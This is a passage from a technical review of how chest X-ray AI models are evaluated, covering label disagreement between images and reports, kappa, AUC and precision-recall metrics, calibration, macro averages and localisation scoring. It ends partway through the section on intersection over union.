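*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) measured the disagreement between image labels and report labels on the 500 CheXpert test studies. The report labels came from a radiologist who read only the impression section of each report. For pleural effusion, both labels were positive in 93 studies and negative in 331. Only the image label was positive in 11, and only the report label in 65.

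The two sources therefore agreed on 84.8% of studies. That figure is flattering, because most patients have no effusion and two people who nearly always answered "no" would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each source kept its own share of positives but assigned them at random. The image labels were positive in 20.8% of studies and the report labels in 31.6%. By chance, both would be positive in 0.208 × 0.316 = 0.066 of studies and both negative in 0.792 × 0.684 = 0.542, so p_e is 0.607. Kappa is then (0.848 − 0.607) / (1 − 0.607) = 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

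This calculation assumes that every "uncertain" report label would have matched the image label. Jain and colleagues also calculated kappa assuming that every uncertain label would have contradicted the image label, so each kappa is a range.

| Category | Positive on image only | Positive in report only | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 101 | 15 | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Lung opacity | 100 | 50 | 0.40 to 0.41 |
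| Atelectasis | 75 | 31 | −0.01 to 0.46 |
| Edema | 26 | 49 | 0.34 to 0.49 |
| Pleural effusion | 11 | 65 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

Kappa averaged between 0.31 and 0.43 over the eight categories with at least 50 positive images. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements traced them to several causes. Patients in intensive care have repeated X-rays, and the reporting radiologist tends not to mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. Earlier images also affect how effusion and edema are reported. A radiologist who sees that yesterday's effusion has shrunk writes "trace residual", but someone who sees only today's image may find too little fluid to call it an effusion. Other disagreements came from mistakes, including an effusion that the original report had missed.

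Some of the disagreement came from the labelling instructions. The report reader had to mark only the most specific category, so a report with edema got no positive label for lung opacity. The image readers marked both. This difference probably explains most of the 223 studies in which "enlarged cardiomediastinum", the parent category of cardiomegaly, was positive on the image only.

Jain and colleagues built the VisualCheXbert labeller to narrow the gap between report labels and image labels. It takes the report text as input but is trained to predict what the image would show. Radiologists could not label hundreds of thousands of X-rays, so the team first trained an image classifier on CheXpert and ran it on the MIMIC-CXR images. They then trained a BERT model to predict the classifier's output from the matching reports. A final regression step, fitted on the CheXpert test studies, turned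 BERT's output into yes-or-no labels. Against the radiologists' image labels, VisualCheXbert had an average F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the CheXpert labeller.

Nearly half of that improvement came from enlarged cardiomediastinum. For pleural effusion and edema, F1 hardly changed. A simple regression on the CheXpert labeller's output, with no new language model, reached an F1 of 0.65. VisualCheXbert's labels would also be a doubtful reference for a benchmark, because it was trained on an image classifier's output. Other image models could score well by making the same errors as that classifier.

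Labels taken from the report and from the image can agree closely when the question is simple. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, asked only whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal. Manually checked report labels agreed with the majority vote of three radiologists on 98.4% of 1,344 NIH images, a kappa of 0.97. Yet Jain and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.29 for the CheXpert category "No Finding", which is much the same question. The mix of patients may explain much of the difference, because a hospital's sickest patients have many borderline and long-standing abnormalities that a report can leave out.

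### The same patients labelled twice

The earlier studies compared labels, but a benchmark also has to rank models. Fytas and colleagues tested whether the choice of reference changes the ranking. They collected 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals, each with a frontal X-ray and its report. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without the reports or any clinical history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the reports without the images.

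They repeated the exercise on 735 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with two differences. No senior radiologist settled disagreements, so an image counted as positive if either reader marked it positive. The readers also labelled the Findings and Impression sections of each report separately.

In the Cambridge set, 469 of 794 positive image labels (59%) were negative in the report, and 245 of 618 positive report labels (40%) were negative on the image. "Negative in the report" usually means the radiologist did not mention the finding. For atelectasis, the first report reader found that 58 of the 650 reports described it, two ruled it out and 590 did not mention it.

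The 59% probably somewhat overstates how much disease the reports omitted. Of the 794 positive image labels, 121 are "No Finding" and the other 673 are for the 12 findings. The two readers gave the "No Finding" label to just 16 and 20 reports, so roughly a hundred of the 469 cases are normal X-rays whose reports lacked that label. Without that category, the share would be closer to 54%.

Report and image labels disagreed in different directions depending on the finding. Of the 165 images labeled positive for atelectasis, 123 (75%) had no positive label in the report. Of the 148 reports labeled positive for consolidation, 93 (63%) had no positive label on the image.

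Fytas and colleagues restricted their main comparison to the four findings with at least 50 positives in either source. Because the labels have three ordered values (negative, uncertain, positive), they used a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement between negative and positive counts four times as much as one between negative and uncertain. The Cambridge results are below, with one figure in the last column for each report reader.

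| Finding | Two image readers | Two report readers | Image against report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23, 0.25 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22, 0.24 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.43, 0.40 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.56, 0.54 |

Consolidation is the clearest case of report labels and image labels measuring different things. The report readers agreed almost perfectly among themselves and the image readers agreed moderately, but the two groups agreed with each other much less. The result for atelectasis is harder to interpret because the image readers barely agreed among themselves. Their low agreement with the report readers may only reflect how hard atelectasis is to judge from an image.

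The final image labels for atelectasis also seem to be one person's opinion. The first reader marked 44 images positive and the second marked 165. The totals after the senior radiologist's review (165 positive, 37 uncertain, 448 negative) match the second reader's exactly.

The MIMIC-CXR kappas were lower for most comparisons.

| Finding | Two image readers | Findings against Impression | Image against Findings | Image against Impression |
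|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Consolidation | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Lung opacity | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Image readers can disagree when a label requires them to guess at the cause of what they see. One reader marked 181 images as consolidation and 23 as lung opacity, while the other marked 40 and 150. They were probably giving different names to many of the same white areas.

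The Findings and Impression sections of the same report, written by the same radiologist, agreed with an average kappa of only 0.34. Atelectasis was positive in 179 Findings sections and 98 Impression sections, as one would expect if radiologists leave minor findings out of the summary. Pneumonia was more common in the Impression, with 54 cases against 36, because that is where radiologists tend to interpret what they have described. The CheXpert labeller's MIMIC-CXR labels come mostly from the Impression, which agreed less with the images than the Findings did.

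The pattern for consolidation also reversed between hospitals. In Cambridge, consolidation was more common in the reports than on the images. In MIMIC-CXR, the reports had 37 or 44 cases, depending on the section, but at least 181 images were positive. Local wording habits seem to matter as much as the finding itself, so the gap is hard to correct with a general rule.

### How the AUCs moved

Fytas and colleagues scored 34 models on the Cambridge images and 26 on the MIMIC-CXR images. Some were ordinary image classifiers, and others were vision-language models, either zero-shot or fine-tuned on labels derived from reports. The table gives the average AUC over all models.

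| Finding | Cambridge, image | Cambridge, report (two readers) | MIMIC-CXR, image | MIMIC-CXR, Findings | MIMIC-CXR, Impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.65 | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Consolidation | 0.77 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Lung opacity | 0.77 | 0.73, 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.81 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Models mostly scored higher against the image labels, including those trained only on report-derived labels. ConVIRT, fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR, had an AUC of 0.79 for lung opacity against the image labels, and 0.64 and 0.63 against labels from the two report sections. That 15-point difference is about five times the largest AUC gain Lian and colleagues reported for CoNNS. The most likely reason is that a report label can depend on the patient's history or an earlier X-ray, which an image model never receives.

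The treatment of uncertain labels may have contributed. Fytas and colleagues excluded uncertain cases from the AUC, and the image readers used "uncertain" far more often than the report readers. In the Cambridge set, 47 cases were labeled uncertain for lung opacity from the images, compared with one or two from the reports. Excluding those cases removes some of the hardest ones from the image-derived test but leaves them in the report-derived test.

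### Spearman rank correlation

To compare two rankings of the same models, Fytas and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation. For n models, with dᵢ the difference between model i's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 against the image labels and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 against the reports. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

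Two rankings can be highly correlated and still disagree about which model is best. If the best of 34 models falls to ninth and the next eight each move up one place, the squared rank differences add up to 64 + 8 = 72, and the Spearman correlation is still 0.99.

Across all the Cambridge models, the correlation between the image-based and report-based rankings was 0.96 for pleural effusion, 0.88 to 0.89 for consolidation, 0.80 to 0.87 for atelectasis and 0.80 to 0.81 for lung opacity. The correlation was much lower among the ten fine-tuned vision-language models, at about 0.2 for atelectasis and 0.55 to 0.63 for consolidation. On MIMIC-CXR, the two rankings of the fine-tuned models for consolidation were uncorrelated.

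These values are low partly because the fine-tuned models score so close together. On MIMIC-CXR, their atelectasis AUCs run from 0.71 to 0.74 against the image labels, and the 95% interval for each is about seven points wide, so small differences in the labels can reorder the whole group. Similarly, the correlation for pleural effusion on MIMIC-CXR is above 0.9 across all models, whose AUCs range from 0.50 to 0.94, but about 0.3 among the fine-tuned models, which all score between 0.92 and 0.94.

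### Which changes of rank exceed the uncertainty

In the Cambridge results, the most striking changes in ranking are at the top. For atelectasis, a fine-tuned version of GLoRIA ranked first against both report readers' labels and ninth against the image labels. MRM, another fine-tuned vision-language model, ranked first against the image labels and fourth against the reports. For consolidation, the model that ranked first against the image labels ranked thirteenth against the reports. This model, from JF Healthcare, is a supervised classifier trained on CheXpert labels, not a vision-language model. For lung opacity, MRM ranked first under every reference, and for pleural effusion, the top ranks barely changed.

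The AUCs show how meaningful these changes are. The table adds two pairs of models whose results changed more clearly, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The "pooled classifier" is a supervised model trained on six public datasets combined.

| Finding | Model | Image labels | Report labels (first reader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | MRM, fine-tuned | 0.77 (0.73–0.80) | 0.74 (0.69–0.79) |
| Atelectasis | GLoRIA, fine-tuned | 0.73 (0.69–0.77) | 0.77 (0.71–0.82) |
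| Consolidation | JF Healthcare classifier | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.77 (0.73–0.80) |
| Consolidation | MGCA, fine-tuned | 0.88 (0.85–0.90) | 0.81 (0.77–0.84) |
| Consolidation | Pooled classifier | 0.88 (0.85–0.90) | 0.75 (0.72–0.79) |
| Consolidation | M-FLAG, fine-tuned | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) | 0.75 (0.72–0.79) |
| Lung opacity | Pooled classifier | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) | 0.75 (0.71–0.78) |
| Lung opacity | PTUnifier, zero-shot | 0.82 (0.80–0.85) | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) |

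GLoRIA's fall from first to ninth reflects a difference of four AUC points, and its interval overlaps MRM's under both references. Four other models share its rounded AUC of 0.73 on the image labels, so it could easily have ranked sixth. The JF Healthcare classifier falls to thirteenth against the report labels, but the first thirteen models there all score between 0.77 and 0.81, and its interval overlaps that of MGCA, which ranks first. Neither case shows that one model is better under one reference and worse under the other.

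Two models can differ even if their intervals overlap. All the models scored the same patients, so an interval for the difference between two models could be narrower than the separate intervals suggest. Fytas and colleagues do not publish intervals for the differences.

The evidence for the other two pairs is stronger. On consolidation, the pooled classifier beats M-FLAG by 11 points against the image labels, with intervals that are far apart, but the two are tied against the report labels. On lung opacity, the pooled classifier and PTUnifier score similarly against the image labels, but PTUnifier leads by seven points against the report labels, again with no overlap. PTUnifier learned directly from report text, so it may have learned when radiologists choose the word "opacity", which is a real ability but a different one from detecting opacity in the image.

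The Cambridge evidence is therefore strongest for comparing different types of model. It is weaker for identifying the best of several similar vision-language models, because 650 patients are too few to distinguish them under either reference.

### Choosing a reference

Many researchers treat expert image labels as the truth. Jain and colleagues call them the "image ground truth", Oakden-Rayner uses them as the gold standard, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* holds that radiologist consensus is the standard in real-world use. The argument is that a model that receives only the image should be scored on what the image shows. With report labels, a model that correctly detects an enlarged heart in an intensive care patient loses credit if the radiologist saw no reason to mention it in the report.

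The main objection is that radiologists looking at the same image often disagree. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, cite kappas between 0.24 and 0.63 for different findings on chest X-rays. They also cite a study in which discussion among the readers raised consensus from 41.8% to 96.8%. Discussion makes a reference more consistent, but the agreed reading can still be wrong, particularly when all the readers lack the same clinical information.

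Fytas and colleagues argue that neither reference is better in general. They say image labels measure what a reader can recover from the X-ray alone, while report labels measure agreement with an interpretation that takes the patient's history into account. They ask researchers to justify the reference for each finding and to state which section of the report the labels come from. The limits of their own image labels support this caution, since all the readers worked at one hospital and each image had only two initial readers.

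Image labels more directly test whether a model can detect pleural effusion from a single X-ray, though the choice of labels makes little difference to the broad ranking of models. Report labels make more sense for a model that also receives the indication and earlier images, or one meant to draft the report a radiologist would have written. Averaging results across datasets can easily mix the two kinds of labels. In Lian and colleagues' results, for example, the CheXpert AUC uses image labels, while the ChestX-ray14 and OpenI AUCs use report labels.

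Neither reference establishes whether a patient has pneumonia. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend correcting the labels with later CT scans, laboratory tests or biopsies where available.

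## What the AUC leaves out

For a given set of labels, the AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks the images. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the probability of ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then seem not to need major surgery. A model can also have a high AUC when most of its alarms are false, and an average AUC across findings can hide a poor result on one of them.

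### False alarms and prevalence

Suppose a model flags 85% of the images that have a finding and leaves alone 85% of those that don't. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.93, similar to CoNNS's 92.0 on CheXpert. Its precision (the share of its alarms that are true) depends on the prevalence π:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

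The table applies this formula to 10,000 images.

| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,550 | 1,050 | 71% |
| 9.2% (pneumothorax in CheXpert's training labels) | 782 | 1,362 | 36% |
| 1% | 85 | 1,485 | 5.4% |
| 0.6% (pneumothorax in the VinDr-CXR test set) | 51 | 1,491 | 3.3% |

Many findings are rare in practice. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection* (2026) describes a comparison of seven commercial tools on 5,235 patients, of whom 1.4% had lung cancer. At that prevalence, about 7% of the alarms from the model above would be correct.

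Whether 5.4% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Van Calster and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from the harm of each kind of error. In their ovarian cancer example, clinicians operate when the probability of cancer is at least 10%, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. Net benefit puts this exchange rate into a score. For N patients and a threshold probability t, it is

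$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With t = 0.1, each false alarm subtracts one ninth as much from net benefit as a true alarm adds. At 30% prevalence, the model's net benefit is 0.255 − 0.105/9 = 0.243, slightly better than the 0.222 from flagging everybody. At 1% prevalence, its net benefit is 0.0085 − 0.1485/9 = −0.008. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, so a department with these preferences would do better without the model at 1% prevalence, although the model's AUC is the same in both populations.

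### Lung nodules at a fixed operating point

A model that writes reports has a built-in threshold, since it either mentions a finding or does not. Mizuho Nishio and colleagues at Kobe University measured where this threshold falls for six such models in *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs*, a preprint of a study that the *American Journal of Roentgenology* published in August 2026. They used 247 Japanese chest X-rays, 154 with a single CT-confirmed nodule and 93 without one. Five models received a general request for a concise report, and the sixth needed no prompt. Two radiologists then judged whether each output described a nodule.

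AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* lists sensitivity, specificity and accuracy for all six. The third column below is 100% minus the specificity.

| Model | Flagged, of images with a nodule | Flagged, of images without one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3% | 29.0% | 43.7% |
| RadVLM | 11.0% | 0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 7.8% | 11.8% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 6.5% | 39.3% |
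| MedGemma-4b-it | 5.2% | 0% | 40.9% |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.6% | 4.3% | 36.4% |

LLaVA-Rad found the most nodules, but it reported them slightly more often in patients without nodules than in patients with them, so its reports gave no useful information about nodules. Its precision of 61% (42 of 69 positive reports) looks high only because 62% of the images contain a nodule. A program that always wrote "nodule" would have an accuracy of 62%, higher than that of any of the six models. Only RadVLM and MedGemma reported nodules more often in images that contained them than in images that didn't, and each missed at least 89% of the nodules.

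The prompt did not mention nodules, so some models might have done better with a direct question. The models gave no scores, so the study can't show whether any of them would rank nodule images above the rest. A model can rank images fairly well and still have low sensitivity at one threshold. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* reports AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 for models that predicted HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment, from tissue slides, but their sensitivity at the default threshold was about 0.07 to 0.08.

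*Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* reports high specificity and low sensitivity for GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 on more than 10,000 chest X-rays. It suggests using them to confirm a pneumothorax, not to rule one out. But high specificity alone is not enough to confirm a finding. GPT-4o-mini had a specificity of 93.5% for nodules, yet it flagged X-rays with and without nodules equally often. At 1% prevalence, a model with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.95 would be right in only 6% of the cases it flags. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested in both studies, so these figures may not apply to current models.

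### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the finding is present. For example, about 80% of the images it gives a probability of 0.8 should have the finding. Zero-shot scores may not be well calibrated, because they depend on how the evaluator scales the similarities.

Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "pneumothorax" and 0.25 with "no pneumothorax". If the evaluator puts the cosines directly into the softmax formula, the probability of pneumothorax is 0.51. If the evaluator first multiplies them by 100, which is the same as setting the temperature to 0.01, the probability is 0.99. The AUC is the same either way, so it doesn't show which probability is closer to the truth.

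Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six contrastive models with two prompts for each finding: "Chest" followed by the name of the finding, and "Chest No Findings". The AUCs below are for MIMIC-CXR images, and the mean AUC is over six findings. The calibration results are for pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, where they also compared images with and without chest drains.

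| Model | Mean AUC | Pneumothorax AUC | Calibration for pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.83 | 0.88 | All probabilities near 0.5 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.81 | 0.88 | Best of the six, but still overconfident |
| CheXzero | 0.78 | 0.80 | All probabilities near 0.5 |
| BioViL-T | 0.67 | 0.66 | Overconfident |
| BioViL | 0.63 | 0.72 | Overconfident |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.54 | 0.45 | All probabilities near 0.5 |

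MedCLIP ranked the images well and CXR-CLIP ranked them no better than chance, yet both models' probabilities clustered near 0.5. When few patients have a pneumothorax, a probability near 0.5 is far too high for most of them. Sourget and colleagues describe a softmax of the two similarities without mentioning a temperature to scale them, so the clustering may come from the missing scaling and not from the models. Fitting a better scale to correct this would require labelled images, so the probabilities would no longer be strictly zero-shot.

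The AUCs may be too high. Sourget and colleagues took 8,950 images from what they call the original MIMIC-CXR test split. They report that this split has 30,359 images, but the official one has 5,159, so some of their test images may have been in the models' training data.

The Brier score measures calibration and ranking together. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label (0 or 1), so lower is better. Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, point out that a model that always predicts 0 has a Brier score of 0.01 when one image in 100 has the finding. A model that gave that image 0.51 and the other 99 images 0.49 would rank them perfectly, but its Brier score would be 0.24.

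They therefore recommend the balanced Brier score, which adds the average for the positive images to the average for the negative ones. The program that always answers 0 then scores 1, and the perfect ranker scores 0.48. However, this score rewards probabilities that would be right if half the patients had the finding. At 1% prevalence, when the model with sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 flags an image, the patient has a 5.4% chance of disease, but the model would get its best balanced score by giving flagged images a probability of 85%.

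Mosquera and colleagues reviewed 68 papers from 2019 and 2020 on chest X-ray classifiers. Of these, 57 used the AUC as the main metric and only nine considered calibration.

### The choice of negatives

Fytas and colleagues note that the AUC is independent of prevalence only if the score distributions of the positive and negative images stay the same. Adding a different kind of patient to the negatives can therefore change the AUC.

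Normal X-rays are usually easy to distinguish from pneumonia. X-rays with heart failure or atelectasis are harder, because they can show similar white areas. A test set's AUC is the average of the AUCs against each group of negatives, weighted by group size. In the RSNA Pneumonia set, 43% of the negatives are normal and 57% show some other abnormality. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.95 against the normal images and 0.75 against the abnormal ones. Its AUC on the whole set is 0.43 × 0.95 + 0.57 × 0.75 = 0.84. An evaluator who kept only the normal images as negatives would report 0.95 for the same model and the same pneumonia patients.

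The negative prompt can make this problem worse. If it is "Chest No Findings", an image with a large effusion should match it poorly, which raises the image's score for every other disease. A model could then reach a good pneumothorax AUC mainly by separating sick patients from healthy ones, especially if most of the negatives are healthy.

### The precision-recall area

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (sensitivity) as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it, often written AUPRC, is usually calculated as average precision. The evaluator takes each image with the finding in turn, sets the threshold just low enough to flag it, and calculates the precision. Average precision is the mean of these values. In the ten-image example from the first section, the four pneumothorax images rank first, third, fourth and seventh. The precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4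 and 4/7, and their average is 0.75.

With ten copies of each negative image, the average precision falls to 0.38, while the AUC stays at 0.79. Random scoring would give an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, which is 0.40 in the original set and 0.06 in the enlarged one. A precision-recall area is hard to interpret without the prevalence. For atelectasis in the CheXpert reports, 96.7% of the studies are positive after excluding uncertain and blank labels, so random scoring would give an average precision of about 0.97.

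Mosquera and colleagues' later article, *Class imbalance on medical image classification* (2024), recommends also reporting a prevalence-adjusted version. Sourget and colleagues define it as

$$\text{AUPRC}_{adj} = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{AUPRC})}{\log(\pi)}$$

The adjusted score is 0 for a random model and 1 for a perfect one, but the adjustment removes only part of the effect of prevalence. Suppose a model scores 90% of the negative images below every positive image and mixes the positives evenly among the remaining 10% of negatives.

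| Prevalence | AUC | Precision-recall area | Adjusted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, found the same problem with simpler corrections. They simulated classifiers on sets of 10,000 cases with 1%, 10% and 50% positives. Subtracting the prevalence from the area under the precision-recall curve, dividing the area by the prevalence, or rescaling it between the prevalence and 1 did not make the results comparable across the three prevalences, while the AUC stayed constant.

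Comparing precision-recall areas between findings is risky because the area depends on how common each finding is. Mosquera and colleagues trained a classifier on ChestX-ray14 that had AUCs of 0.91 for edema and 0.89 for effusion, but precision-recall areas of 0.05 and 0.39. They conclude that it is of little use for detecting edema. Their conclusion is a fair warning about false alarms at edema's prevalence in the test data, but the areas do not show that the classifier recognises edema less well than effusion.

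MedCLIP and MedImageInsight both have an AUC of 0.88 for pneumothorax on the same MIMIC-CXR images. However, the adjusted area under the precision-recall curve is 0.74 for MedCLIP and 0.63 for MedImageInsight, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. MedCLIP must therefore have fewer false positives among its highest-scoring images.

### Which area suits rare findings

Many researchers consider the area under the precision-recall curve a better metric than the AUC when positives are scarce. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that the claim is wrong and that the two metrics differ mainly in which ranking mistakes they penalise.

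In the ten-image example, the negative image at 0.90 ranks just above the positive at 0.80, and the negative at 0.50 ranks just above the positive at 0.40. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.79 to 0.83. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.75 to 0.83, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.77. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting any such ranking mistake raises the AUC by the same amount, while the precision-recall area rises more for mistakes at higher scores.

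They recommend the AUC for comparing models when nobody has specified how the model will be used, or when missing a case is very harmful, as in cancer screening. In the second situation, clinicians would set a low threshold, so the mistakes near it would matter most. The precision-recall area suits tasks where false positives are expensive, such as choosing a few molecules for laboratory tests.

The area under the precision-recall curve can favour patient groups with more disease. In a simulation with 5% prevalence in one group and 1% in the other, choosing model changes by this metric mainly helped the higher-prevalence group, and in one version the AUC of the lower-prevalence group fell. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence.

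There is a reasonable case for precision-recall curves. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, by Saito and Rehmsmeier, uses simulated classifiers to show that two models can have the same AUC even if one ranks cases well among the highest scores and the other ranks them poorly. Mosquera and colleagues add that much of the ROC curve describes thresholds with too many false alarms for practical use. According to a post on the blog Blopig, the area under the precision-recall curve is biased when researchers use it to optimise a model, but is suitable for evaluation. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition on electrocardiograms, uses average precision to select models because it reflects the top of the ranked list. It also warns against comparing average precision between datasets with different prevalence.

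For readers who care about the highest-ranked cases, Richardson and colleagues offer an alternative, which is to calculate the AUC only up to a false-alarm rate of 0.1. This partial AUC distinguishes between the classifiers that Saito and Rehmsmeier's argument relies on, and it does not change with prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues object that any such cutoff is arbitrary, because the acceptable false-alarm rate depends on prevalence and the sensitivity achieved.

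McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone is not a reason to prefer AUROC or AUPRC over the other. Their advice on screening is harder to apply to chest X-rays, because a department can follow up only so many alarms, however serious a missed case may be. At 1% prevalence, a specificity of 0.85 already means about 17 false alarms for each true one. Sensitivity at a stated specificity would be more directly useful to that department than either area. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, similarly points out that neither area shows how many false alarms clinicians would face.

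### Averages over several findings

The macro average is the mean AUC over several findings. With six findings, a gain of 0.12 on one of them raises the macro average by 0.02, the same as a gain of 0.02 on each of the six. The macro average can therefore hide differences between findings, as it does for two of the models that Sourget and colleagues tested.

| Finding | MedCLIP | MedImageInsight |
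|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Consolidation | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Macro average | 0.83 | 0.81 |

MedCLIP's average AUC across the six findings is 0.02 higher than MedImageInsight's. MedCLIP scores higher on four findings, ties on one and scores clearly lower on cardiomegaly. The two averages would be equal if MedImageInsight's pneumonia AUC rose by 0.12, to 0.81. The ranking also depends on the choice of findings, since MedImageInsight leads by 0.85 to 0.84 in the average for cardiomegaly, consolidation and pneumothorax alone. The figure that Sourget and colleagues give after each average, such as ±0.06 for MedCLIP, is the spread across the six findings and doesn't show how precisely they measured the average.

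The macro average gives a rare finding the same weight as a common one, even though the rare finding's AUC may depend on very few patients. If two of the 18 pneumothorax images in the VinDr-CXR test set moved from the bottom of a model's ranking to the top, the pneumothorax AUC would rise by 0.11, and an average over six findings would rise by nearly 0.02. CoNNS's lead on ChestX-ray14 was smaller, at 0.008. If that score is a plain mean over 14 findings, a gain of about 0.11 on any one of them could produce the whole lead.

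## How localisation is scored

A model can have a good AUC for pneumothorax and still rely on the wrong part of the image. Localisation scores compare the region a model marks with the region a radiologist marks, but each metric misses some kinds of error. Research groups also calculate the same metric in different ways, so one model's score on one dataset can differ threefold between papers.

### From a model to a heatmap or box

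With a contrastive model such as CoNNS, the similarities between the phrase and each image patch form a coarse grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the X-ray. An image 224 pixels wide with 32-pixel patches gives a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers about 2% of the image.

Other models contain cross-attention layers, which calculate weights for how strongly each image region is linked to each word. Evaluators can use these weights as a map. Vilouras, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Medical Phrase Grounding with Off-the-shelf Diffusion Models*, took them from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The model had been trained to generate chest X-rays from report sentences. They gradually turned a real X-ray into noise, ran the network with the phrase to be located at each step, and averaged the weights from 4 of its 11 cross-attention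 layers and 60 of the 300 steps.

A third group of models predicts boxes directly. *ChEX* (Müller, Kaissis and Rueckert, 2024) describes a model that predicts three boxes for each text prompt, each with a confidence score. Some generative models write the corner coordinates of a box in their answer.

To turn a heatmap into a region, the evaluator usually rescales its values to run from 0 to 1 and keeps the pixels above a threshold.

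### The pointing game

Lian and colleagues score localisation for CoNNS with the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest-valued pixel in the heatmap lies inside the reference box. It needs no threshold.

The chance that a random point hits a box equals the box's share of the image area. If the box around an enlarged heart is half as wide as the image and a third as high, a random point hits it 17% of the time. For a nodule whose box is 5% as wide and 5% as high as the image, the rate is 0.25%. A fixed point where the middle of the heart usually appears would hit the heart box far more often than a random point, because the heart is in nearly the same place on every frontal X-ray.

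High scores for large findings are therefore weak evidence of localisation ability. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested the contrastive model CARZero on the ChestX-ray14 images that have bounding boxes. It hit 99.3% of enlarged hearts and 24.1% of nodules. Although low, the nodule score is probably about a hundred times the chance rate, whereas a model that always points to the same spot could match the heart score.

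The pointing game also uses only the heatmap's highest-valued pixel. A heatmap that is bright over both lungs scores a hit if its peak falls inside the box. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, marking one side is enough for a hit.

### Intersection over union

Intersection over union (IoU) does take the size of the region into account. For a predicted region P and a reference region R, it is

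$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{|P \cup R|}$$

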